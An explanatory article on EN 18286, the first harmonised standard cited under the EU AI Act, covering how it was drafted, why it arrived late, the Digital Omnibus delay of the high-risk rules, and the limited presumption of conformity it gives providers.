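# EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act

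## What did the European Commission publish, and what is a harmonised standard?

EN 18286 is a European standard for quality management in organisations that develop artificial intelligence. It sets out policies, procedures and records that such an organisation can use to ensure that its AI systems comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization) wrote it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of European countries.

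On 14 October 2026 the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, where EU law appears, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 of 12 October. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, lists it as a decision on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced the step on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

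Lawyers call the publication of a standard's reference "citation". The Official Journal gives only the standard's number and title, and the standards bodies keep the text. Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat a company that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Citation is routine in other fields. Three months earlier, the Commission had adopted the same kind of decision for digital product passports, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026). EN 18286 is the first standard cited under the AI Act.

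### From the final vote to citation

The national members of CEN and CENELEC voted on the final text in the spring of 2026. The vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also places the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July. Most likely, the June date marks the result of the vote and the July date marks the formal approval that followed.

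The standard itself was published later in July. BSI, the British standards body, announced it on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). BSI remains a member of CEN although the United Kingdom has left the EU. CEN and CENELEC published their own notice on 30 July. From then on, companies could obtain and apply EN 18286. The Commission cited the standard in October, about twelve weeks after BSI's announcement.

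News reports presented both the July publication and the October citation as the arrival of the "first" AI Act standard, and the two are easy to confuse. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's notice of 30 July, already called the text "the first harmonized European standard" for the Act. That was correct under the EU's Standardisation Regulation (Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012), which defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a recognised body has adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law. The definition does not mention the Official Journal, but many people in the trade use the term only for standards that the Commission has already cited there. The iTeh catalogue, for instance, labelled EN 18286 "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act after the vote had closed.

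Between late July and 14 October, a company that followed EN 18286 had no presumption of conformity, so its legal position was the same as if it had designed its own quality system. The German legal scholar Tretow (2026) says that harmonised standards acquire their de facto force only through publication in the Official Journal.

The standard remains voluntary, and the decision that took effect on 14 October created no new obligation. Digital Policy Alert also lists the standard itself as "in force" since that date, which could suggest otherwise. The legal duty that the standard supports does not apply yet either, because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

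### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models (the large models behind products such as ChatGPT) by their capabilities. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. Some systems are subject only to disclosure duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. Most of the Act's detailed product rules apply to high-risk systems, which fall between these two groups. The Act applies in stages and will take full effect in 2028 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended it in July 2026.

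An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as ranking job applicants. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which the law firm Arthur Cox groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

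A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk rules also apply to an AI system that is itself such a product, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans can fall into this group because it may itself be a medical device.

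Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a program for ranking job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to fill vacancies, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A chain that builds such a program for its own recruitment is both. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the provider's duties.

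For the system itself the Act sets what EU product law calls essential requirements. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply with them, and Articles 9 to 15 cover seven subjects:

| Article | Subject | What the provider has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data and data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine them for bias |
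| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the system, before it goes on sale, in enough detail for authorities to assess it |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Give deployers instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limits |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it |
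| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it |

These requirements describe results, and most leave much undefined. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or method of measurement. A provider of hiring software will not learn from it how many wrong rankings are too many, or which applicants to test the program on.

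EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is separate from the seven subjects because it concerns the provider's organisation rather than the AI system. The article requires a quality management system, documented in written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The standard is therefore meant for providers. According to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. CEN and CENELEC are less exact in their July notice, where they present it as a help in "applying a high-risk AI system", which sounds like the work of a deployer. The supermarket chain in the example has its own legal duties under the Act, and EN 18286 was not written to meet them, but the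 chain can ask its supplier whether the supplier works to the standard.

### Why private bodies write the technical detail

This way of regulating products is four decades old. Until the 1980s the European Community tried to write technical specifications directly into its directives, and ministers from every member state had to agree on them. Negotiations took years, and some of the specifications were out of date by the time they became law. In 1985 the Community adopted what it called the New Approach. According to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, legislation in the fields concerned then contained only essential requirements. The technical detail moved into standards. A reform in 2008 added common rules on testing bodies and market surveillance, and the system has since been called the New Legislative Framework.

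*From Policy to Practice* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's training slides for technical committee officers, explains that public authorities set goals in mandatory law, while private, independent organisations write voluntary standards on how to reach them, in line with the state of the art. The slides list the industries that work this way, including toys, machinery, medical devices, fertilisers, railways and now AI.

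An example from machinery shows how the two levels work together. EU law requires the maker of a food slicer to reduce the risks from noise as far as technical progress allows, but sets no decibel limit. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), another set of slides, offers a model clause for a standard on slicers, under which the machine shall not exceed an emission sound pressure level of 70 dB(A). An engineer can test that in an afternoon. The maker may still show by other means that the slicer is quiet enough, but few will choose to build their own case when they can use the standard's limit.

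The AI Act follows this model, although its subject fits less well. The New Approach directives dealt mainly with physical dangers, for which engineers had measurements and decades of accident records. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as a job applicant's right not to suffer discrimination, and there is no unit for measuring these. EN 18286, as a quality management standard, avoids part of the problem because it prescribes how a provider should organise its work and leaves the performance of each system to other standards. That may help explain why it was ready first, though it could also draw on a long tradition of management system standards.

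### How a request becomes a cited standard

The Commission starts the procedure by issuing a standardisation request, a formal document that lists the standards it wants, what each must contain and when it is due. According to CEN-CENELEC's training slides, a standard cannot be cited without such a request. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but they may not attach conditions to their acceptance, such as a promise of funding, and once they accept they must deliver on time. The list of standards is exhaustive. CEN and CENELEC can merge or split items if they give reasons, but any other change needs a new request. Each request also has an expiry date, after which they have no legal basis for offering the Commission a standard under it.

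For AI the Commission has issued two requests. It made the first in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and the second on 23 June 2025, when the final text was law. In the recitals of the later document, the European Commission notes that CEN and CENELEC had accepted the earlier request and that their work was under way. In its published answers to common questions about AI standards, the European Commission lists ten areas in which it has asked for standards:

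- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management for providers, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment, meaning the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market

The list is similar to the table of essential requirements but not identical. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity each have their own entry, although Article 15 covers all three, and technical documentation has no entry. The list also includes quality management and conformity assessment, which come from other parts of the Act. EN 18286 covers one of the ten entries.

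CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to their joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021, two years before the first request. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. The foreword to CEN-CENELEC's public draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), records that the Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. A working group on "operational aspects" wrote the text. Several EU officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors". The Commission says that their task is to keep the work in line with the Act and to spot weaknesses early, and that they take no part in the drafting.

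The Commission says that it generally prefers international standards where they fit. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an existing international standard for AI management systems, did not fit because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard, which the standards bodies call "homegrown".

Before a draft developed within CEN-CENELEC is released to the public, it goes through two checks. Staff at the CEN-CENELEC management centre have 15 working days to check its compliance with the drafting rules, its references to other documents, and its Annex ZA, the table showing which clauses of the standard correspond to which requirements of the law. Outside consultants then assess whether the draft can support the legislation. Many drafts fail, and the main reasons CEN-CENELEC gives for negative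 assessments between January 2024 and November 2025 include an Annex ZA that links the wrong clauses to the law or is too vague, wording that leaves users room for arbitrary choices, and tests that different people cannot repeat with the same result.

A limit of 70 decibels easily meets criteria like these, but a clause on how a company's management should assign responsibility for AI compliance is harder to make fit, because an auditor has to judge documents and habits, and two auditors may disagree. The slides do not distinguish between the two sorts of standard, so EN 18286 had to express organisational duties in terms that an outsider could verify.

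The public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. In an enquiry, the national bodies circulate a draft in their countries, collect comments and give their position. The committee then works through the comments, revises the text and submits it to a second quality check. Finally, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the text as it stands. For EN 18286, that vote closed on 11 June 2026.

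After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act and is not obliged to accept it. Under Article 10(6) of the Standardisation Regulation, the Commission publishes the reference if the standard satisfies the requirements the standard aims to cover. According to CEN-CENELEC's slides, a harmonised standard need not cover every relevant requirement of a law, provided that Annex ZA states the coverage correctly. By publishing the reference to EN 18286, the Commission accepted that the standard adequately covers the provisions listed in its annex. The decision does not assess whether any particular AI system is accurate or fair.

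The Commission considers the procedure too slow. On 6 October 2026, less than a week before it adopted the decision on EN 18286, it proposed a reform that would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and open the work to organisations beyond the recognised European bodies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the reform is meant to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than four years from the first request to citation. That is faster than the average and within the new target, if the Commission counts in the same way, but it was still too late for the dates the Act originally set.

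## Why did the standard come late, and how did that change the AI Act's dates?

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 left little time for writing standards. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products a year later. Providers need standards well before these dates because they have to write procedures, train staff and document systems that may already be partly built. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in late July 2026. In the same few days, an amendment to the Act took effect that postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months. Lawmakers cited the lack of standards as one reason for the delay.

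### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission issued its first request, C(2023) 3215, on 22 May 2023, with a target date of 30 April 2025. The Act was still a proposal, so the Commission could only ask for standards and supporting documents on the technical areas in the proposal.

The drafters started work before the Act was final, which was reasonable because the final Act allowed only two years between its entry into force and the first high-risk rules. But Parliament and Council were still rewriting the text the drafters were working from, and it was not final until mid-2024, about a year into the work. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays".

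On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with C(2025) 3871. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025), covers the same ten subjects but follows the adopted law. It asks for harmonised standards with detailed technical specifications for Articles 9 to 15 and for Article 17, which EN 18286 addresses. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". CEN and CENELEC must also give the Commission access to their project plan and report every three months instead of twice a year.

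The new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request, was unrealistic from the start. CEN and CENELEC had already said in April that the work would run into 2026, because the drafts still had to go through editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes (Euronews, 2025). The Commission may have held to August because a later date would have left providers less than a year to prepare. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too, according to European Parliament Research.

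The revised request expires on 28 February 2027, and that date matters more in practice than the others in the request. Any standard finished later will need an extension or a new request. The first high-risk rules apply nine months after the request expires.

### Why drafting took so long

CEN and CENELEC explained the delay in slides for the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet. They said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who joined the work had never drafted a standard before.

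Consensus is slow partly because so many people take part. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025. Over 1,000 more followed the work in national mirror committees, which prepare each country's position. Objections also go through several rounds. The project editor proposes an answer to each comment, the commenters can ask the working group to reconsider it, and the group then settles the disputed points in meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the group responsible for risk management was still working through such requests clause by clause.

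The committee lacked people with experience of drafting standards, and perhaps people with time. With so many participants, it is hard to blame the delay on a simple lack of experts. The Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees the whole standards programme, also seems to have seen a shortage of capacity. On 30 September 2025 it stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments.

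The standards also had to reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission's request defines as technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. This was another obstacle, because much of AI testing had no such body of practice. In late 2025 the international standards committee for AI was still finishing a general overview of how to test AI systems. Its document on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, was at an earlier stage. A statistical method for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, was in its final ballot until April 2026. JTC 21 did not expect even working drafts on dataset quality and bias before December 2025, seven months after the first deadline.

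The need to protect fundamental rights made the task even harder. The Commission's request obliges CEN and CENELEC to help eliminate or minimise risks to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the drafters had little to copy from product standards. Commission officials took a more active part in the working groups than usual, especially on fundamental rights. In October 2025, when the standards should already have been complete, ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, presented a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects these rights. It is impossible to say how many months this work added, but the drafters plainly had to develop their methods as they worked.

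In many fields the committee could have saved time by adopting an international standard, but the Commission allowed this only where the text was compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. The Commission had already found the main international standard for AI management systems unsuitable. Some international work was usable, including a standard on system logging that JTC 21 developed jointly with the international committee, which led the project. The drafters expected this standard to support Article 12 "at least in part", so it might not cover everything the article requires.

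Relations between the European and international committees also suffered. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* describes a pause in their cooperation and a complaint that Europeans get "two bites at the cherry" because their national bodies vote in both committees.

EN 18286 is a management standard, so most of these problems should have affected it least, but it still ran into trouble when the national members had to agree on it.

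### The shortcut of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025, both deadlines had passed and CEN and CENELEC had published none of the requested standards. At a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October, their Technical Boards adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains how the measures were to work.

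National members normally vote twice, first on the draft in the public enquiry and then, in the Formal Vote, on the text the committee has revised after their comments. The most far-reaching measure in the October package allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They would leave the enquiry comments to the next version, which JTC 21 would start working on immediately after publication.

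With direct publication, members would have lost both the second ballot and the revision before it, and companies could have received a standard some months earlier with known faults in it. CEN plans to offer direct publication more generally from early 2027, but on stricter terms. According to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a committee can use it only if it has considered all comments and agreed to make no technical changes.

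The Boards also asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the texts for information and final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, identifies the drafts' subjects as the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias. EN 18286 was not among the six because its working group had agreed on a text on the day the Boards' meeting began.

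The leaders of several AI standards projects objected at once. In a letter on 23 October, they asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They mainly argued that handing the texts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Critics quoted by CMS extended this objection to the shortened procedure and warned that it was likely to do serious harm.

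CEN and CENELEC replied the same day in a statement carried in MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). They called the departure from the usual process exceptional and said it was meant to ensure timely delivery. They also said they had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent groups such as small firms, consumers and workers. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns.

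Both sides had a point. Companies could not prepare for August 2026 using standards that did not exist, and even an imperfect text is useful to them if it is available. But the authority of these standards rests on the claim that everyone concerned had a say. It is also bad to leave known errors in a standard that gives legal protection, because a provider can follow the faulty clause and still benefit from the presumption of conformity until a new version appears.

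### How EN 18286 was approved

The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, after the working group had unanimously approved the draft. It closed in late January 2026, and the draft failed. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national members, and those members must represent enough of the population. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft met neither requirement and drew 1,288 comments.

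The national vote could fail even though the working group was unanimous, because experts in a working group speak for themselves, while a national body votes after consulting companies, authorities and other groups at home. The shortcut may also have contributed to the failure, because a national body that wanted changes had little reason to vote in favour if a positive result could have put its comments off until the next version. Ongoing projects are confidential, so this remains a guess.

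The shortcut depended on a positive vote, so when the vote failed, EN 18286 took the ordinary route. The editor prepared answers to all the comments, and the working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March to discuss those that experts still contested. The national members then held a Formal Vote, which closed on 11 June, almost six months before the due date of 2 December listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue.

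The adoption date supports this account. Under the rules in CEN's *Formal Vote*, staff circulate the result one business day after the deadline, and an approved text counts as ratified exactly one month later. The vote closed on Thursday 11 June, so the result was due on 12 June and ratification on 12 July, which matches the date in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

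If the January vote had been positive, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft as it stood. The ordinary route added some months but gave the committee a chance to improve the text. One difference is that the catalogue entry says the standard is primarily for suppliers of high-risk systems, while the scope clause of the October 2025 draft does not.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

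On 19 November 2025, before the enquiry had produced a result, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Six days earlier, CMS had told its clients that there was "no firm sign of a broad delay". At about the same time, the Commission was pressing the drafters to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) expected that the package would not significantly affect JTC 21's work.

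Under the proposal, the Commission would first decide that adequate standards, common specifications or guidelines were in place. The high-risk rules would apply six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

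Parliament and Council dropped the condition and kept the final dates. Under the regulation the EU enacted in July 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, whether or not the standards are ready. The regulation delayed the rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems and by twelve months for AI in regulated products.

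The conditional start would have spared providers from having to comply before they had the tools. But a company would not have known its deadline until the Commission acted, and might then have had only six months to prepare. The Commission would also have controlled the start of a law that Parliament and Council had adopted. Fixed dates let everyone plan, but the rules cannot start earlier if the standards arrive early, and they will start without standards if these are late again. According to recital 40 of the regulation, the Commission should ensure that the support is in place in due time, but the dates do not depend on this.

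The two versions might have led to nearly the same result in practice. The Commission would have had to declare the support adequate before 2 June 2027 to bring the Annex III rules forward, and by October 2026 it had cited only EN 18286.

The rest of the amendment was harder to negotiate. On 28 April 2026 the two sides talked for about twelve hours without agreement, according to a Reuters account repeated in longform.social's *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026). The talks broke down because some governments and members of Parliament insisted on exempting industries that already have their own safety rules.

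The enacted text partly meets that demand. It removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, machine makers can rely on those under the AI Act. For the other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's duties can be limited there.

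Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to a footnote in the regulation. European Parliament Research dates the adoption to 29 May, which is inconsistent with that timeline. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply six days later, with no cited standard for any of them.

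### The arguments for and against the delay

Supporters of the postponement argued mainly that it would limit costs and improve legal certainty. In the recitals, Parliament and Council say that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the August 2026 date could significantly increase costs. They also warn that without standards and guidance, authorities in different countries could interpret the same requirement differently. A provider of hiring software might then satisfy the authority in one country but not the authority in another.

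Missing standards were the reason people cited most often for delaying the law, but the recitals also attribute the delay to member states, which were late in setting up their supervisory authorities and the national arrangements for checking high-risk systems. Even if JTC 21 had delivered everything on time, some providers might have had no authority to answer to.

Opponents replied that the delay leaves people unprotected for longer. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so fast. They asked lawmakers to make the delay as short as possible and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Standards are also voluntary, so a provider can meet the Act's requirements without one.

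Some duties depend on standards more than others. It is hard to demand an "appropriate" level of robustness when experts have not agreed how to measure it, but a provider can write instructions for use, keep technical documentation and appoint someone to handle complaints without waiting for JTC 21. The lawmakers postponed all these duties together. The extra time looks generous for Article 17, since providers will have had a cited standard for more than thirteen months when the duty first applies.

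The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market. Under the amended Article 111, its rules for high-risk systems apply to an older system only if the provider significantly changes the design after the date the rules start to apply. A system counts as older if the first unit of its type and model came onto the market before that date. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can still sell the same program in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The postponement gives providers sixteen more months to bring such systems to market.

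This open-ended exemption excludes systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. The amendment did not change the separate date that the original Act set for AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and criminal records.

### What applies when

The last of the Act's rules, those for high-risk AI in regulated products, begin to apply on 2 August 2028, and in that sense the Act takes full effect in 2028. Some older systems will have until 2030 to comply, and others may never have to. The dates below follow the amended Act and the timeline by European Parliament Research. As of early December 2026, the rules in every row up to and including 2 December 2026 apply.

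| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the article on staff knowledge of AI, and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, but not the high-risk requirements |
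| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply; each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing AI |
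| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, including the duty to run a quality management system |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I; corresponding requirements for machinery apply by this date under machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the EU's large border, visa and criminal-record databases must comply if they were in place before 2 August 2027 |

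## What legal protection does a provider gain by following the standard?

The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40(1) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains only narrow protection, because the standard covers almost none of the essential requirements for the AI system itself. That protection is also open to dispute, because Article 40(1) does not clearly extend to quality management.

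### The wording of Article 40(1)

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the amended Act with the changes marked. Under Article 40(1), a high-risk AI system that conforms to cited harmonised standards "or parts thereof" is presumed to meet the essential requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A parallel rule applies to general-purpose AI models.

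The presumption applies only if the provider actually conforms to the standard. Buying the standard and advertising conformity is not enough if staff skip the procedures. The article does not require a certificate, but the provider will need records to show that it conforms.

The words "or parts thereof" allow a provider to follow only some clauses. For example, a company with its own well-tried process for reporting incidents can keep it and use EN 18286 for everything else. The presumption of conformity then covers everything except the incident process, which the company must justify on its merits. However, a provider of biometric systems that applies only part of a standard may lose the option of self-assessment.

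Citation applies to a particular edition, here EN 18286:2026. If CEN and CENELEC publish a revised edition, it will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too.

The limit on coverage is the most important part of the rule, and Annex ZA shows where it lies.

### The burden of proof

Without a cited standard, the provider has to make its own case that its system complies. Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can ask for all the information needed to demonstrate that a system meets the essential requirements. For example, if an authority asks the maker of hiring software how it manages its training data, the company has to describe the procedures it designed and explain why they are good enough. If the authority isn't convinced, it can treat compliance as unproven.

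According to the European Commission, when a provider follows a cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The provider can show that it follows the relevant clause without having to argue that the clause is adequate. Article 21 still requires it to give authorities access to its documentation, and Article 18 requires it to keep the documentation of its quality management system for ten years after the AI system goes on the market.

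An authority can rebut the presumption. By contrast, a bank that complies with the governance rules of financial services law is "deemed" under the Act to fulfil most of the duty to run a quality management system. Lawyers usually read "deemed" as final and "presumed" as open to proof to the contrary.

Article 40 does not list the ways to rebut the presumption, but its wording implies at least two. An authority can show that the provider does not follow the standard, so the presumption never arose. It can also accept that the provider follows the standard but show that the provider still breaches the Act. With a quality management standard, the first is probably easier, because interviews and records reveal when daily practice differs from written procedures. For the second, the authority would have to specify what Article 17 requires beyond the standard, but the article mostly lists topics.

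If a member state or the European Parliament thinks the standard itself is at fault, it can object under Article 11 of the Standardisation Regulation. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Restricting it removes the presumption of conformity for the part of the standard concerned, while withdrawing it removes the presumption entirely.

In the public enquiry draft of October 2025, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), CEN and CENELEC warn that the presumption lasts only as long as the reference stays on the list in the Official Journal, and they advise users to check the list frequently. The European Commission has withdrawn references for machinery standards, and its *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) lists them alongside those that still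 gave a presumption.

Withdrawal would not make a provider's quality management system unlawful, but the provider would have to prove again that its procedures meet Article 17 to keep using them. Withdrawal would probably matter more for quality management than for product design, because the provider has to keep its quality system running after the product goes on sale.

### What Annex ZA covers

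The table below gives the content of Table ZA.1 in Annex ZA, from the October 2025 draft. The middle column summarises the Act. CEN and CENELEC may have changed rows or clause numbers in the final text, so a provider should check the published table before relying on any of them.

| Provision of the Act | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation ready before sale and kept up to date | 8.7.1 |
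| Article 17(1), first sentence | A documented quality management system that ensures compliance | 4.1 to 4.4, 5.1, 5.3.1 to 5.3.3, to the extent that Article 17 covers the obligations |
| Article 17(1)(a) | Strategy for regulatory compliance, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 |
| Article 17(1)(b) | Design and design control | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| Article 17(1)(c) | Development and quality control | 8.4 |
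| Article 17(1)(d) | Testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Article 17(1)(e) | Technical specifications, including standards | 4.4 |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, subject to a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(h) | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Article 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
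| Article 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| Article 17(1)(l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| Article 17(1)(m) | Responsibilities of management and staff | 5.3.1 to 5.3.3 |
| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 17(3) and (4) | Providers with quality or governance duties under other EU laws | No row |
| Article 72 | Post-market monitoring system and plan | 9.4 |

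The draft covers all thirteen lettered points of Article 17(1), but for risk management, Clause 8.1 gives a presumption of conformity only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. EN 18286 gives no presumption for Article 9, so the provider has to prove compliance with it by other means. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard, prEN 18228, for that purpose.

Article 17(2) requires a provider to implement the quality management system in proportion to its size. The Omnibus reworded this paragraph to mention small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and small mid-cap companies, which are the next size up. All of them must still be as rigorous as compliance requires. The standard's drafters presumably left the proportionality rule out because they could not say in general how much is enough for a firm of ten people. A small provider can cite Article 17(2) to justify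 scaling down a procedure, but it cannot rely on a presumption that it has scaled it down correctly. The same problem arises under Article 63, which allows simplified compliance with the duty to have a quality management system. The Omnibus extended that option from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

The absence of Article 17(3) and (4) matters less, because both concern how a provider may fulfil the duty and leave little for a standard to cover. Paragraph 3 allows a provider that already runs a quality system under another EU product law to include the AI Act's points in it. Paragraph 4 applies to financial institutions such as banks.

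### Whether the presumption extends to Article 17

Article 40(1) grants the presumption for Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3 and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Read literally, Article 40(1) would give a company that follows every clause of EN 18286 a presumption only for the first sentence of Article 11(1), the one row of the table that belongs to Section 2.

Another difficulty is that the article's opening words refer to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 describes how a company should work. An AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, cannot meet requirements to have a quality policy or train staff.

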